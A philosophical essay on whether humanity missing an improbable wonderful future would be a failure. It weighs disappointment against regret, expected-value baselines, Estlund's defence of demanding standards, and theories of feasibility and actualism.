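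Another difficulty is deciding whose misfortune it would be to miss the wonderful future. Feldman's formula and principle E both concern what is good or bad for a particular person, who exists whether or not the event happens. But most of the people who would enjoy the wonderful future will never exist if it doesn't come about. Nagel says that Beethoven's childlessness may have been a cause of regret to him, or "a sad thing for the ...", but was no misfortune for the children he never had. So missing the wonderful future could be a misfortune for people now alive who might have shared in it, or perhaps for humanity as a group, if a group can suffer one. Otherwise it is just sad for the world. It could still be called a massive failure, because a failure doesn't require a victim, but principles about individual lives would then support or refute that claim only by analogy.

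### Disappointment, wishing and regret

The philosopher Travis Timmerman has proposed distinguishing two attitudes, one tied to what a person could reasonably expect and the other to the good that was possible. People who hold a losing lottery ticket might then have no reason for real disappointment but every reason to wish they had won. Draper allows for something similar in a note. He says that most people would reasonably prefer to be omnipotent, but they don't want it in the sense that would leave them dissatisfied without it.

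This would let both sides be right, the objector about disappointment and the person making the claim about the second attitude. But the second attitude also fits the lamp, since it makes sense to wish that one had found it. If calling the missing future bad means only that, the objector can agree and add that not finding the lamp is bad in the same way. The second attitude can support a stronger claim only if it also excludes very remote possibilities.

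Philosophers also disagree about whether disappointment always involves a thwarted expectation. In *Dead Sea Apple Cases of Disappointment*, Mariqueo-Russell (2025) notes that standard definitions include one, but suggests that it may be necessary only for disappointment to be fitting, not for it to exist. This is only an intuition in a footnote, and the paper's argument doesn't depend on it, but it is plausible. Parents who enter a sick child in a trial of a drug that rarely works may be crushed when it fails, even though they knew the odds. Nobody would tell them they aren't disappointed. Likewise, someone who grieves for a future that had a 0.001 chance of happening hasn't misunderstood their own feelings, though those feelings may not be fitting.

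Mariqueo-Russell also distinguishes disappointment about outcomes from disappointment in people. A teacher who thinks a student should be honest may predict that the student will cheat and still be disappointed in them for it. We can't learn about this second kind of disappointment from Draper's lottery, because people aren't disappointed in lottery machines in this way.

Economists drew a related distinction when they built emotions into the theory of choice. In *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Bell (1985) noted that a person who wins $10,000 as the top prize in a lottery may be much happier than one who wins the same sum as the lowest prize. In another example, a $5,000 bonus delights an employee who expected nothing and disappoints one who expected $10,000. Loomes and Sugden (1986), in *Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty*, independently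 proposed that people feel disappointment when a result is worse than they expected and elation when it is better. Regret, as Bell (1982) described it in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, can instead arise when a person learns after a decision that another option would have been better.

*On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies* (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2000) illustrates the difference with two actions whose results depend on which of five equally likely states of the world occurs.

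| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | $250 | $100 | $100 | $0 | $50 | $100 |
| Action B | $0 | $250 | $100 | $100 | $50 | $100 |

If state 2 occurs, someone who chose A gets exactly the average, so by that standard they have no reason to be disappointed. But they do have a reason for regret, because B would have paid $150 more. If state 5 occurs, someone who chose B gets only half the average and may well be disappointed, but they have nothing to regret, because A would have paid the same.

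In one of the studies that Zeelenberg and colleagues review, participants recalled an intense experience of either regret or disappointment and rated it on a nine-point scale. Those who recalled regret felt more strongly that they should have known better (7.32, against 5.75 for disappointment) and had a stronger urge to correct their mistake (6.80 against 4.89). Those who recalled disappointment felt more powerless (7.08 against 5.84). These findings describe what people feel, not what they ought to feel, but they fit the theory, since people control their choices and not the state of the world.

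This matters because a low probability can come from either source. Ignoring ruin, suppose first that the best future will arrive in only one state of the world in a thousand, whatever anyone does. If it doesn't arrive, people may be disappointed, but they have no choice to regret. Suppose instead that some course of action would certainly bring about the best future, but there is only one chance in a thousand that people will take it. The probability is 0.001 in both cases, but in the second, people have reason to regret missing the best future, even though everybody predicted the wrong choice. The regret is as large as the whole difference of 990. We therefore can't tell from the probability alone whether regret would be fitting, and an objector who mentions only the probability has dealt, at most, with disappointment.

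### Does the likely outcome fall short of what was "expected"?

Even disappointment is less simple than the objector suggests, because there are several things that a person might compare an outcome with. In Loomes and Sugden's model it is the average. Chauveau and Nalpas, in *A Theory of Disappointment*, write the model as

satisfaction = u(w) + D(u(w) − E[u]).

Here u(w) is the value of the result, and E[u] is the probability-weighted average value of all possible results. D is the feeling, which is zero when the result's value equals the average and increases with the difference. People who anticipate these feelings take them into account when they choose. If the feeling were proportional to the difference, elation and disappointment would cancel out on average, and anticipating them would change no decisions. Anticipated feelings do change decisions when, for example, disappointment weighs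 more heavily than elation, as Zeelenberg and colleagues assume.

With the numbers used so far, the average value of the future is 9 and the mess is worth 10. In the model, the arrival of the mess would bring mild elation. That suits the objector very well, but it depends on how good the best future is. Suppose that the best future is worth 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, and that nothing else changes. The average is now

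(0.001 × 1,000,000) + (0.8 × 10) + (0.199 × 0) = 1,000 + 8 + 0 = 1,008.

The mess now falls 998 short of the average.

| Value of the best future | Average outcome | Most likely outcome | Mess compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | 10 | 1 above |
| 2,000 | 10 | 10 | equal |
| 10,000 | 18 | 10 | 8 below |
| 1,000,000 | 1,008 | 10 | 998 below |

The most likely outcome and the median (the middle outcome, weighted by probability) both stay at 10 throughout, and only the average changes. In the last row, no possible outcome is anywhere near the average of 1,008, and the future has a 999 in 1,000 chance of falling at least 998 short of it. An average need not be a typical outcome, or even a possible one. For example, families can have 1.7 children on average, though no family can have exactly 1.7.

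The objection that nobody fails by missing what was never expected works only if "expected" means "most likely". If it means the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, a mediocre future may fall very far short of what was expected, and the objection can become an argument for calling that future a massive failure. People who believe in a wonderful future often think it would be many thousands of times better than a mediocre one, so the objector cannot use the average against them.

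This doesn't show that the mess is a misfortune. If a lottery sells a million tickets and offers one prize of $500,000, the average ticket wins 50 cents, and 999,999 people fall short of the average. Hardly any of them have suffered a misfortune. But each falls only 50 cents short, so the example doesn't show whether a large shortfall would be a misfortune.

The next table compares Draper's own judgments with both meanings. Its figures for the lottery and the value of the trip are invented.

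| What the person missed | Chance of getting it | Value | Chance × value | Draper's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aladdin's lamp | 0 | Enormous | 0 | Not a misfortune |
| Prize for climbing Everest barefoot | 0 | $1,000,000 | 0 | Not a misfortune |
| Lottery jackpot | 1 in 10 million | $10,000,000 | $1 | Not a misfortune |
| Sweepstake prize | 1 in 3 | $1,000,000 | About $333,000 | Somewhat inclined to say misfortune |
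| Trip to Barcelona | 95% | $2,000 | $1,900 | Misfortune, perhaps not a great one |
| Jackpot, with the winning ticket in hand | Nearly 100% | $10,000,000 | Nearly $10,000,000 | Misfortune |

His confidence in his verdicts follows the chance column. He is surer about the trip than about the sweepstake, although the sweepstake involves far more money. The severity of the disappointment he allows seems to follow the column that multiplies chance by value, since losing the sweepstake merits "rather severe" disappointment and missing the trip is a small misfortune. We can't tell from his cases which column matters when a good is both very unlikely and almost unimaginably valuable, because the only such good on his list is the lamp, which doesn't exist.

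Each column gives implausible results if it is the only one that counts. If only the chance matters, losing a one-in-a-thousand chance of a cure for every disease would be no more of a misfortune than losing the same chance of a free lunch. If only the product matters, someone who gives the genie a one-in-a-trillion chance, and thinks three wishes are worth a trillion times as much as a good life, would have to regard every day without the lamp as a disaster. Nagel's limit on remote possibilities would block that result, but a limit that also excluded a chance of 0.001 would need a defence other than "it was never going to happen".

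Other economists have dropped the average. In Delquié and Cillo's *Disappointment without prior expectation*, disappointment can come from comparing a result with any outcome the person failed to get. Chauveau and Nalpas list further models in which people compare the result with the best possible outcome or with the level they aspire to. These comparisons resemble the best-attainable and adequacy baselines, and they show that economists think a result can disappoint in ways other than falling short of a prediction. But the models describe how people feel, so they cannot show which comparison someone ought to make.

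People's feelings may also be a poor guide to what they are missing. Zeelenberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which students took a test that supposedly predicted their success in a career. As the time to learn their results approached, the students lowered their estimates of how well they had done, but only if the test concerned the career they wanted. In an earlier experiment by Tom Pyszczynski, participants who had a low chance of winning an attractive prize persuaded themselves that it wasn't so attractive after all, but they didn't do this with an unattractive prize. We would expect people to be calm about a very good but very unlikely future whether or not calm is justified, so the objector can't treat their calm as evidence that there is nothing to mind.

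The objector's best option is to drop the appeal to what was "expected" and claim that missing a sufficiently unlikely good is not worth minding, however good it would have been. Draper's example of a losing lottery ticket gives this some support. But this is a substantial claim about which responses are fitting, and it needs a probability threshold that neither Draper nor Nagel supplies. It also doesn't rule out regret where people could have chosen better.

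## Does a bad default lower the standard?

The objector claims both that the wonderful future is very unlikely and that the default future is a mess. The second claim matters because people often judge things by what they had reason to expect. Nobody says that a toddler who can't play chess has failed at it. If a mess is all that anyone had reason to expect from humanity, then perhaps a mess is not a failure.

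The argument's first premise is that an outcome is a failure only if it is worse than what people had reason to expect, meaning what was most likely. The second is that a mess is the most likely outcome. It follows that the mess is not a failure. The first premise is the weak one, because it lowers the standard whenever the forecast gets worse.

### Meeting a standard by expecting less

Suppose a hospital forecasts that 2 in every 100 patients will catch an infection after surgery, and 6 do. The hospital has done badly by its own forecast. If it had forecast 6, it would have met the standard with the same number of infections.

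The objector can answer that the expectation has to be reasonable, so a hospital can't improve its record just by expecting more infections. But it can still do so by neglect. If the staff stop cleaning the operating theatres, 6 infections in 100 soon becomes the reasonable forecast, and the standard drops. The standard would therefore be lowest for those who have behaved badly for longest. A neighbour who kept breaking promises and letting plants die would eventually no longer count as failing anyone.

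The biologist Daniel Pauly described a similar problem in fisheries science in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). He pointed out that each generation of scientists tends to measure changes against the stocks it found at the start of its career. Suppose a stock begins at 100 and shrinks by 30% during each career. It falls to 70, then 49, then about 34, then 24. Each generation reports a 30% loss, but none reports the total loss of 76%. A similar thing happens among people who fish for a living. In Mexico's Gulf of California, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day ever as young fishers had on theirs, yet few of the young fishers realised that large species had once been common.

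The objector's rule is even more forgiving than the habit Pauly described. His scientists notice losses during their own careers because they compare the current stock with the stock when they started, not with a forecast. If a scientist started with a stock of 70 and correctly predicted a fall to 49, there would be no shortfall under the objector's rule.

The analogy is limited because the fish once existed, whereas nobody has ever had the wonderful future, so nobody can have forgotten it. The example also doesn't show that the oldest or highest baseline is the right one. Fishing reduces the stock, and in a simple textbook model the largest sustainable catch comes from a stock at half its natural size. By that measure, a stock of 50 is a success even though half the fish are gone, and a stock of 24 is too low whatever anyone predicted. The target depends on what people want from the sea,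 rather than on the forecast or the largest possible stock.

### Standards that nobody will meet

In *Utopophobia*, the philosopher David Estlund (2014) defends what he calls "hopeless" theories of justice, whose standards people will almost certainly never meet. To the objection that people will never do what such a theory requires, he replies that the theory doesn't predict that they will.

Estlund accepts, for the sake of argument, that nobody has to do what they are unable to do. But being unlikely to do something is different from being unable to do it. He almost certainly won't dance like a chicken while giving a lecture, though he easily could. If people could meet a standard but won't, the fault lies with them, not the standard. Adopting an easier standard because people are more likely to meet it, he writes, "is not moral reasoning at all". Most of us already accept this outside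 politics. Probably nobody gets through life without telling a lie they shouldn't have told, and we don't conclude that such lies are permissible.

A harder case is one where people can't bring themselves to do what a standard requires. *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (Estlund, 2011) describes a man named Bill who dumps his rubbish by the side of the road. He has no phobia or compulsion, but he is so selfish that he can't muster the will to take it to the dump. It would be silly for him to claim that his selfishness releases him from the requirement. The claim is no better if Nina, Kim and eventually every other human can say the same of themselves. So even if selfishness is part of human nature, it doesn't lower the standard. If it did, people could defend cruelty by showing that it is natural too.

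This argument depends on what it means to be able to do something. On Estlund's account, people can do something if they would tend to succeed if they tried and did not give up. Bill passes this test. Someone who wants to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack does not pass, although they might draw it. So the argument protects a demand for the wonderful future if people would tend to reach it by trying, and it is unlikely only because they won't try. The argument would not protect the demand if reaching that future were mostly a matter of luck, like drawing the card.

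A forecast still matters when people decide what to do. Estlund borrows an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, in which Professor Procrastinate has a duty to accept and write a book review, but will never write it if he accepts. So he arguably ought to decline, since accepting would only leave the journal waiting. But he still ought to accept *and* write the review, and declining doesn't excuse him from that. Estlund's political example is a market devised by Joseph Carens, in which taxes make everyone's income equal but people work as hard as if they could keep what they earned. If people wouldn't work that hard, setting up the market would be a mistake, but it may still be true that they ought to set it up and do the work. Likewise, someone who expects a mess may be right to concentrate on preventing ruin, and may still say that people ought to have done much better.

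It may not be clear who ought to have done better. In *Precis of Utopophobia*, Estlund (2020) describes a patient who will die unless one doctor, Slice, operates and another, Patch, stitches the wound. Surgery without stitches would make the death agonising. Each doctor will go golfing whatever the other does. Slice shouldn't cut, because nobody will stitch the wound, and Patch has no wound to stitch. Neither seems to have a duty to act alone, yet it seems wrong to leave the patient to die. Estlund suggests that a moral requirement can apply to the two acts together without being either doctor's own obligation. One could answer that each doctor is at fault for not being ready to help if the other would. But if Estlund is right, humanity could fail morally even if each government correctly believed that acting alone would be useless or harmful.

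### What the realists reply

Political realists object to moral standards that ignore how politics works, though Estlund (2017) notes that realism is a family of views. William Galston argues in *What “realistic utopias” are — and aren’t* (2016) that political theory should guide action, so what it requires must be possible in a sense that suits politics. Because people vary in their capacity for morality and justice, he thinks we must not expect even a reasonably just society. In an earlier article, he called the yearning for a world beyond politics "at best diversionary, at worst destructive". According to *Justice in Theory and Practice*, John Rawls also treated a just society as a goal for political action, and concluded that it must be compatible with the facts about human beings, including their foibles.

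Estlund agrees that a practical goal needs a reasonable chance of success, and that pursuing a hopeless one can be wasteful or disastrous. But he denies that a standard for judging a society must also be a sensible goal for that society. A doctor can judge that a patient is gravely ill without having a treatment to recommend. This seems a good answer in the dispute about the future. Someone who calls the mess a failure is judging it, and can still agree with Galston that aiming directly at the best future would be a bad plan.

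Hall (2016), in *Skepticism about unconstrained utopianism*, criticises the view that we can work out how to live only by first asking which principles would govern perfectly moral people, because different imagined situations, all with morally flawless people, would produce different principles. Estlund's argument about likelihood mostly avoids this objection because it doesn't assume that people *are* good, only that they may have to be better than they will be. The objection is more serious for someone who bases the standard for humanity on the best future they can imagine, since other people may imagine quite different ones.

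Philosophers have also questioned whether Bill is able to take his rubbish to the dump. David Wiens challenged the claim that people are sometimes able to do what they can't bring themselves to do, and Estlund defended it in *Reply to Wiens* (2015). Nicholas Southwood argues that the objection built on Bill's case fails, though he thinks its failure points to another way of resisting appeals to human nature. These criticisms don't show that the argument from expectations works. If the critics are right, deep selfishness may lower a standard, but only by making people unable to meet it. An objector who starts from the forecast that people won't do better would still have to show that they are unable to.

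### What counts as good enough?

Estlund argues that pessimism about meeting a standard is no reason to lower it, but his argument doesn't tell us what the standard for a future should be. Some of Draper's examples help here because they involve people who have too little even though nobody expected them to have more.

One case is the woman in a sexist society who predictably never gets the chance she should have had to develop her talents. Estlund considers the same kind of injustice from the side of men, some of whom can't stand to be at a business meeting with a woman. People may have to take this aversion into account in practice, but it doesn't cancel the requirement to hold meetings without discrimination. The expectation that women in such a society will have no careers results from the injustice, so it can't be the standard for what they are owed.

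Draper also imagines that all humans lose the ability to enjoy anything during the last six months of their lives, and that they can no more avoid this than they can find a magic lamp. He is somewhat inclined to say that it would be fitting to be troubled by the joyless months, although it isn't fitting to be troubled by the lack of a lamp. His explanation is that a person can flourish without the lamp, whereas nobody fares even reasonably well during six months without enjoyment.

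This suggests a way to set the adequacy baseline. If the people in the mess lack things that nobody can fare well without, their future is inadequate even if it was certain to happen. It also isn't enough for the good in their lives to balance the bad. Draper describes a person who learns that a brain injury will leave her unable to suffer or to enjoy anything, so that the rest of her life will be neither good nor bad. She would be horrified, and rightly. (The example doesn't isolate the effect of need, because she was also likely to have a much better life, and Draper says that this is one reason for her distress.)

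Draper tries to use the same argument to show that death is always an evil. The dead enjoy nothing, so it seems that they can't be faring well enough. He finds two obstacles. People who don't exist yet also enjoy nothing, and neither does someone in suspended animation for a million years before waking to live out a full life. Yet they have nothing to complain about, so what counts as "well enough" depends on the circumstances.

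The other obstacle helps the objector more. It would be silly to be dissatisfied with never feeling more joy than a human can feel. If natural limits on the quality of life help determine what is good enough, natural limits on its length may too, and then it is unreasonable to want a longer life than any human can have. An objector could similarly argue that human history is good enough, even if it is a mess, when it is the best that creatures like us can manage.

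But this would lower the standard to what is *possible*, not to what is likely, a distinction Draper himself uses. Even if it is unreasonable to want more than a human being can have, it isn't unreasonable to want a good human life, which may need a certain number of years. So even in his plague-ridden world, where few people live past twenty, people could say that twenty years is not enough.

Draper's argument about loss depends on people's attachment to what they lose, and not just on how much they benefit from it. He has enjoyed visiting New York, but as a Californian he might not mind never going back. Woody Allen would be deeply depressed to leave it for good, because it is his city. Another benefit can't simply replace what a person is attached to. Draper would dread losing a dear friend forever even if a spell would make him forget her and someone else would immediately take her place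 in his affections. In the same way, a future better overall than the present might still merit sadness if people had lost their languages or the power to govern themselves. Draper holds this view tentatively. Epicureans would say that it is foolish to become attached to things that can't last. He replies that a life without attachments may be impoverished, but admits that he hasn't settled the matter.

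### Adequate, but not the best

The objector's own wording suggests that some standard still applies even when we expect a bad future. Estlund remarks that it would surprise nobody if people were never very good, but that this thought refers to a standard they don't meet. Calling the expected future "a mess" also implies a standard that it doesn't meet. If expectations alone set the standard, a mess that everyone expected would just be normal.

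It doesn't follow that the standard is the best possible future. Suppose we add a fourth outcome to the earlier example, a good future worth 300, and give it a probability of 0.1, taken from the mess. This future is well above the adequacy baseline of 100, although it is 700 below the best. Suppose also that the people in it have everything they need and are owed. The fact that most of the alternatives were much worse is no reason to call this future a failure and is, if anything, a reason for relief.

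Draper's remarks about old age support the same conclusion. An eighty-year-old in excellent health may reasonably be disappointed to learn that they will die sooner than expected. But considering how many others die younger should temper their disappointment, because it shows that eighty years is "a pretty good hand". Missing out on more usually matters less to people who have already done well.

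A standard can also be false because it demands too much sacrifice, even if people could meet it, as Estlund grants. The original version of Carens's market required everyone to earn as much as possible before tax, so parents could not have read bedtime stories to their children unless this made them more productive. Carens later accepted that this requirement was too strict. A duty to bring about the best possible future, however much people now alive had to sacrifice, would face the same criticism regardless of how likely people were to fulfil it.

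So even if the default is bad, we can still call the mess a failure, and how far it falls below an adequate standard is a reason to do so. Calling the good future a failure too requires a further argument, such as showing that people could have had the best future with little extra effort or sacrifice and carelessly let it go.

### If almost every outcome is a failure

The objector may also complain that the word "failure" has become useless. If every future except the best counts as a failure, and the best has a probability of 0.001, then "failure" covers 99.9% of the probability. Similarly, a weather forecaster who called every day "bad" unless it was perfect would nearly always be right, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

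Information theory gives a way to measure this. It counts information in bits, where the result of a fair coin toss is worth one bit. If an outcome has a probability *p* of passing some test, then learning whether it passed is worth, on average,

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

If only the best future passes, *p* is 0.001 and the answer gives about 0.011 bits of information. If every adequate future passes, the good future does too, so *p* rises to 0.101 and the answer gives about 0.47 bits, roughly forty times as much.

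This is a fair complaint about how useful the word is, but it doesn't show that the word is inaccurate. Everybody is mortal, for example, even though the word doesn't distinguish one person from another. A verdict that covers nearly every case can also be informative to someone who didn't expect it. If a whole class fails an exam, the result won't help rank the students, but the head teacher may learn a great deal from it about the lessons. Similarly, people who think a near-best future is easy to reach would learn a lot if they came to believe that almost every likely future is a failure.

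Another reply is that failure has degrees. Estlund allows for this when he writes that a society may have justice "either fully or to some stated degree". In the example, we can express each shortfall as a percentage of the baseline.

| Outcome | Value | Probability | Shortfall from adequacy (100) | Shortfall from the best (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best future | 1,000 | 0.001 | None | None |
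| Good future | 300 | 0.1 | None | 70% |
| Mess | 10 | 0.7 | 90% | 99% |
| Ruin | 0 | 0.199 | 100% | 100% |

Stating the degree of failure helps, since "a 70% failure" and "a 99% failure" describe different outcomes. But it helps less when the best future is extremely good. If the best future were worth 1,000,000, the good future would be a 99.97% failure and the mess a 99.999% failure. The percentages would still rank the outcomes correctly, but anyone who heard only "massive failure" could not tell whether everybody had enough or nobody was left alive.

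Shortfalls from adequacy don't have this problem, because they don't depend on how good the best future is. So people who want the word "failure" to be informative have good reason to keep it for futures that are not good enough. When a future is adequate, they can still say that humanity missed a far better one, and how much better it was.

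## What makes a path to an unlikely outcome live?

The reply to the objector is that a live path to the wonderful future exists, however unlikely that future is. But everyone with a lottery ticket has a path to the jackpot, which is to keep the ticket and wait for the draw. When the ticket loses, nobody says that its holder has failed massively, and Draper is inclined to think that losing isn't even a misfortune. If "a live path exists" means only that the wonderful future could happen, the objector can accept that and keep the objection.

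The person making the reply must be making the stronger claim that people could do something to give the wonderful future a real chance. To test this claim, we need to know what it takes for people to be able to bring something about.

### Possible, believable and feasible

An outcome is logically possible if it involves no contradiction, and physically possible if it breaks no law of nature. In both senses, someone who knows no medicine could perform delicate brain surgery, since a human hand can make every necessary movement. Brennan and Southwood use this example in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (2007) to show that an action can be possible without being feasible. Feasibility is closer to practical possibility. In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Gilabert and Lawford-Smith say that something is feasible, roughly, if people could actually bring it about.

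Whether a path is live, in the sense that matters here, doesn't depend on what anyone believes. A gambler may stake everything on a system for beating the roulette wheel that doesn't work. In the 1840s, most doctors did not believe Ignaz Semmelweis when he told them that washing their hands would prevent deaths in childbirth, but they could have washed their hands anyway and saved many women. The philosopher William James used the word "live" differently. In *The Will to Believe* (1896), he called a hypothesis live if it strikes the person considering it as a real possibility, and he measured this by the person's willingness to act on it, so the same hypothesis can be live for one person and not for another.

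Belief still matters because people rarely attempt what they think is hopeless. Brennan and Southwood point out that a team that believes it can win keeps trying. They also repeat John Broome's story of a sick man who recovers faster the more optimistic he is, but always a day later than he expects, so his beliefs help him even though they are false. Telling people that a path is live may therefore make them more likely to take it, but that effect is not evidence that the path is live.

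Southwood and Wiens argue in *“Actual” Does Not Imply “Feasible”* that an outcome isn't feasible if it would be a fluke. They imagine a mining company that will go bankrupt unless it finds $10 billion by early next week. The chief executive has run out of ideas and suggests buying a lottery ticket. The ticket might save the company, but only by a fluke, because the company would still go bankrupt if the details of the draw were even slightly different. By contrast, Holly Lawford-Smith proposed in 2013 that an outcome is feasible if somebody can do something that gives it any chance above zero. The ticket makes the rescue feasible on that test, so the person making the reply needs a stricter one.

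Southwood and Wiens argue that an event can happen without having been feasible beforehand, because flukes happen. In 1944 Nicholas Alkemade, a gunner in a burning British bomber, jumped from about 18,000 feet without a parachute and survived, but jumping was not a feasible way to get down safely. People who defend ambitious proposals often say that ending the slave trade once seemed impossible too. Southwood and Wiens don't claim that abolition was a fluke, but the fact that it happened doesn't by itself show that it was feasible beforehand. A better argument from history would identify what the abolitionists did that worked and show that people could do something similar now.

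### What would happen if people tried?

A person may be able to do something they are very unlikely to do, as Estlund's chicken dance showed, so likelihood is the wrong test of feasibility. Brennan and Southwood's example is a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper instead of watching his daughter play hockey. He could easily go, but he won't try. They therefore propose that an action is feasible if the agent has a "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying".

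In *The feasibility issue*, Southwood gives two political examples. The Australian government could settle refugees in Australia instead of holding them offshore. It is strongly disposed not to try, but it would probably succeed if it tried. By contrast, it could not eradicate recreational drugs, however hard it tried. A forecaster might give both outcomes the same tiny probability.

Southwood also lists some mistakes people make about feasibility. One is to judge something infeasible merely because it is unlikely, which is close to what the objector does in saying that the wonderful future was "never going to happen". Another is to confuse a proposal with a more demanding version of it. Someone may dismiss a carbon-neutral economy as infeasible when only the version without higher petrol prices is. Similarly, the wonderful future might be out of reach only if nobody is willing to give anything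 up for it.

Brennan and Southwood don't say how high a "reasonable" probability has to be. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith use two tests, one binary and one graded. An outcome fails the binary test if a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or nature, rules it out. Soft constraints, such as economic or cultural obstacles, make success harder but can change. The graded test compares outcomes by how likely success is given these soft constraints. A perpetual motion machine fails the binary test, while a world government passes it but does badly on the graded test.

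The graded test is more useful here, because winning the lottery passes the binary one. Under the graded test, a path can be more or less live. How live it has to be depends on the stakes, since a chance that is negligible for one decision may matter for another.

### Two ways to get one in a thousand

Suppose that the best future will not come about unless people make a joint effort. Its probability is then

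P(best future) = P(people make the effort) × P(success if they do).

Two outcomes can each have an overall probability of 0.001 but differ in how likely people are to try and how likely trying is to work. In one case, which we can call the neglected effort, people have only a 0.01 chance of trying, but they would have a 0.1 chance of success if they tried. In the other, the long shot, people are certain to try and have a 0.001 chance of success.

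The table uses the earlier values of 1,000 for the best future and 10 for the mess. For simplicity, it assumes that the effort itself has no downside and that people get the mess if they don't try or if the effort fails.

| | Neglected effort | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that people make the effort | 0.01 | 1 |
| Chance of success if they do | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Overall probability of the best future | 0.001 | 0.001 |
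| Chance that nobody made the effort, given that the mess arrives | 99.1% | 0% |
| Expected gain from making the effort | 99 | 0.99 |

In the long shot, people do all they can and are unlucky. They fail in the sense that they don't reach their goal, but there is nothing they should have done differently, much as with a losing lottery ticket. In the neglected effort, if the mess arrives, almost certainly nobody tried, although trying would have given the best future a probability of 0.1, a hundred times the forecast of 0.001. This looks like a failure of agency, meaning a failure to do something people could have done. The low forecast doesn't excuse them, since it is low mainly because of what they were going to choose.

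Accounts of feasibility can also treat the two cases differently. If feasibility were overall probability, the best future would be equally feasible in both. On Lawford-Smith's test of a chance above zero, it is feasible in both. If we grade feasibility by the chance of success given an attempt, it is a hundred times more feasible in the case of the neglected effort. It may still not count as feasible on Brennan and Southwood's account, because one in ten is arguably less than a "reasonable" probability. But *making the effort* could still be feasible. A surgeon can't promise to save a patient who has a one-in-ten chance, but can operate, and would fail the patient by not bothering to.

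By not trying, people gave up an expected gain of 99, not the full 990. That is still nearly ten times the value of the mess, so "massive" may be a fair word for it. But saying "we could have had the best future" overstates the loss, since people could only have been sure of a decent chance at that future.

The difference between the cases also depends on which effort we mean. Suppose the effort in the long shot is one project with a 0.001 chance of success, and people could have attempted a hundred such projects with independent results. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.095, so a success among the hundred would be much less of a fluke than the success of any particular project. People who tried only one were unlucky, but they also passed up an almost one-in-ten chance. Before calling a missed outcome a lost gamble, we should therefore ask whether people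 could have made an effort that was more likely to succeed.

### People who can't bring themselves to try

The neglected effort looks like a failure partly because we imagine people who are lazy or indifferent, like the father in bed. But people may fail to try for other reasons. Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological phobia of jellyfish, and that someone is drowning in water full of harmless ones. Phelps would easily save the drowning person if he tried, but his phobia makes him incapable of trying. The conditional account implies that the rescue is feasible for him. Many people find this mistaken, though some philosophers accept it.

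One could defend the account by saying that Phelps is able to save the swimmer and merely can't bring himself to do it, much as Estlund says of selfish Bill and his rubbish. Southwood and Gilabert (2016) argue in *Ability and Volitional Incapacity* that this defence can't handle cases like the phobia without exposing the conditional analysis of ability to other counterexamples.

The dispute about the future therefore depends on why people have only a 0.01 chance of making the effort. They resemble the father if they would rather spend the money on something else, but they may be more like Phelps if fear or hatred makes the effort unthinkable to them. We can't tell which from the number, since a person might overcome a phobia one time in a hundred. Incentives may be a better guide, and the philosopher Zofia Stemplowska has proposed an account of feasibility based on them. The father would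 probably get up for $1,000, whereas Phelps, as Southwood imagines him, might not enter the water for any sum. If governments that call a policy unthinkable adopt it as soon as an election depends on it, they could have adopted it before.

People also can't follow a path that they have no way of finding. Suppose a safe opens with a six-digit code, and a thief who doesn't know the code gets one attempt. The thief could type any of the million codes, including the right one, but can't open the safe in any useful sense. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) proposes that "John can swim across the river" means that there is some *practically available* action such that, if John tried to do it, he would swim across. Live paths seem to need a similar restriction. Some sequence of laws, inventions and agreements may well lead to the wonderful future. But if nobody could recognise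 it, humanity is in the thief's position, and the chance that matters is the chance that people's best guess would work.

### Professor Procrastinate

Someone can also be able to take every step on a path and still be certain to stop halfway. In Jackson and Pargetter's example, Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book, but if he agrees to do it, he will never write the review. If he declines, somebody else will write a worse one. As Chung describes the case in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (2019), the worst result is that he accepts and doesn't write, because then nobody reviews the book.

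The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes the dispute that cases like this have led to. Possibilists hold that Procrastinate ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best series of actions he can perform. Actualists hold that he ought to decline, because declining would actually turn out better than accepting.

The usual objection to possibilism is that acting on its advice may cause a disaster. If a life depended on the review, telling Procrastinate to accept would be terrible advice. Possibilists answer that he has an unconditional duty to accept and write, and also a duty to decline *given* that he won't write. They can agree that a friend should advise him to decline, because good advice need not be true. Fred Feldman gives the example of a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend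 on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right.

The usual objection to actualism is that it lets people off too easily. The less reliable Procrastinate is, the fewer invitations he has a duty to accept. Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, avoid the worst of this. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes them as holding that Procrastinate ought to decline and also ought to accept and write. He can't do both, but they reply that he can still do everything he ought to do. He ought to decline only because he wouldn't write after accepting, and that would no longer be true if he did accept and write. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) also quotes them as holding that the right options to compare depend on the question. We compare accepting with declining if we ask whether he should accept, but whole courses of action if we ask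 whether he should accept and write.

So Jackson and Pargetter, like the possibilists, can accept Estlund's conclusion that people can still be required to start *and* finish a project when we predict they won't finish it. Someone who expects later generations to abandon a great project, leaving things worse than if nobody had begun, may be right to oppose starting it and still say that humanity ought to start and finish it.

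Other actualists count fewer paths as open, because they use a narrower sense of ability. Procrastinate can write the review in the broad sense, because he can take each step when the time comes. He has the narrow ability now only if wanting now to write the review would lead him to write it. If nothing he resolves today will make him write next month, he lacks that ability today. By this standard, a path that takes a century of steady effort may not be open to anybody now alive.

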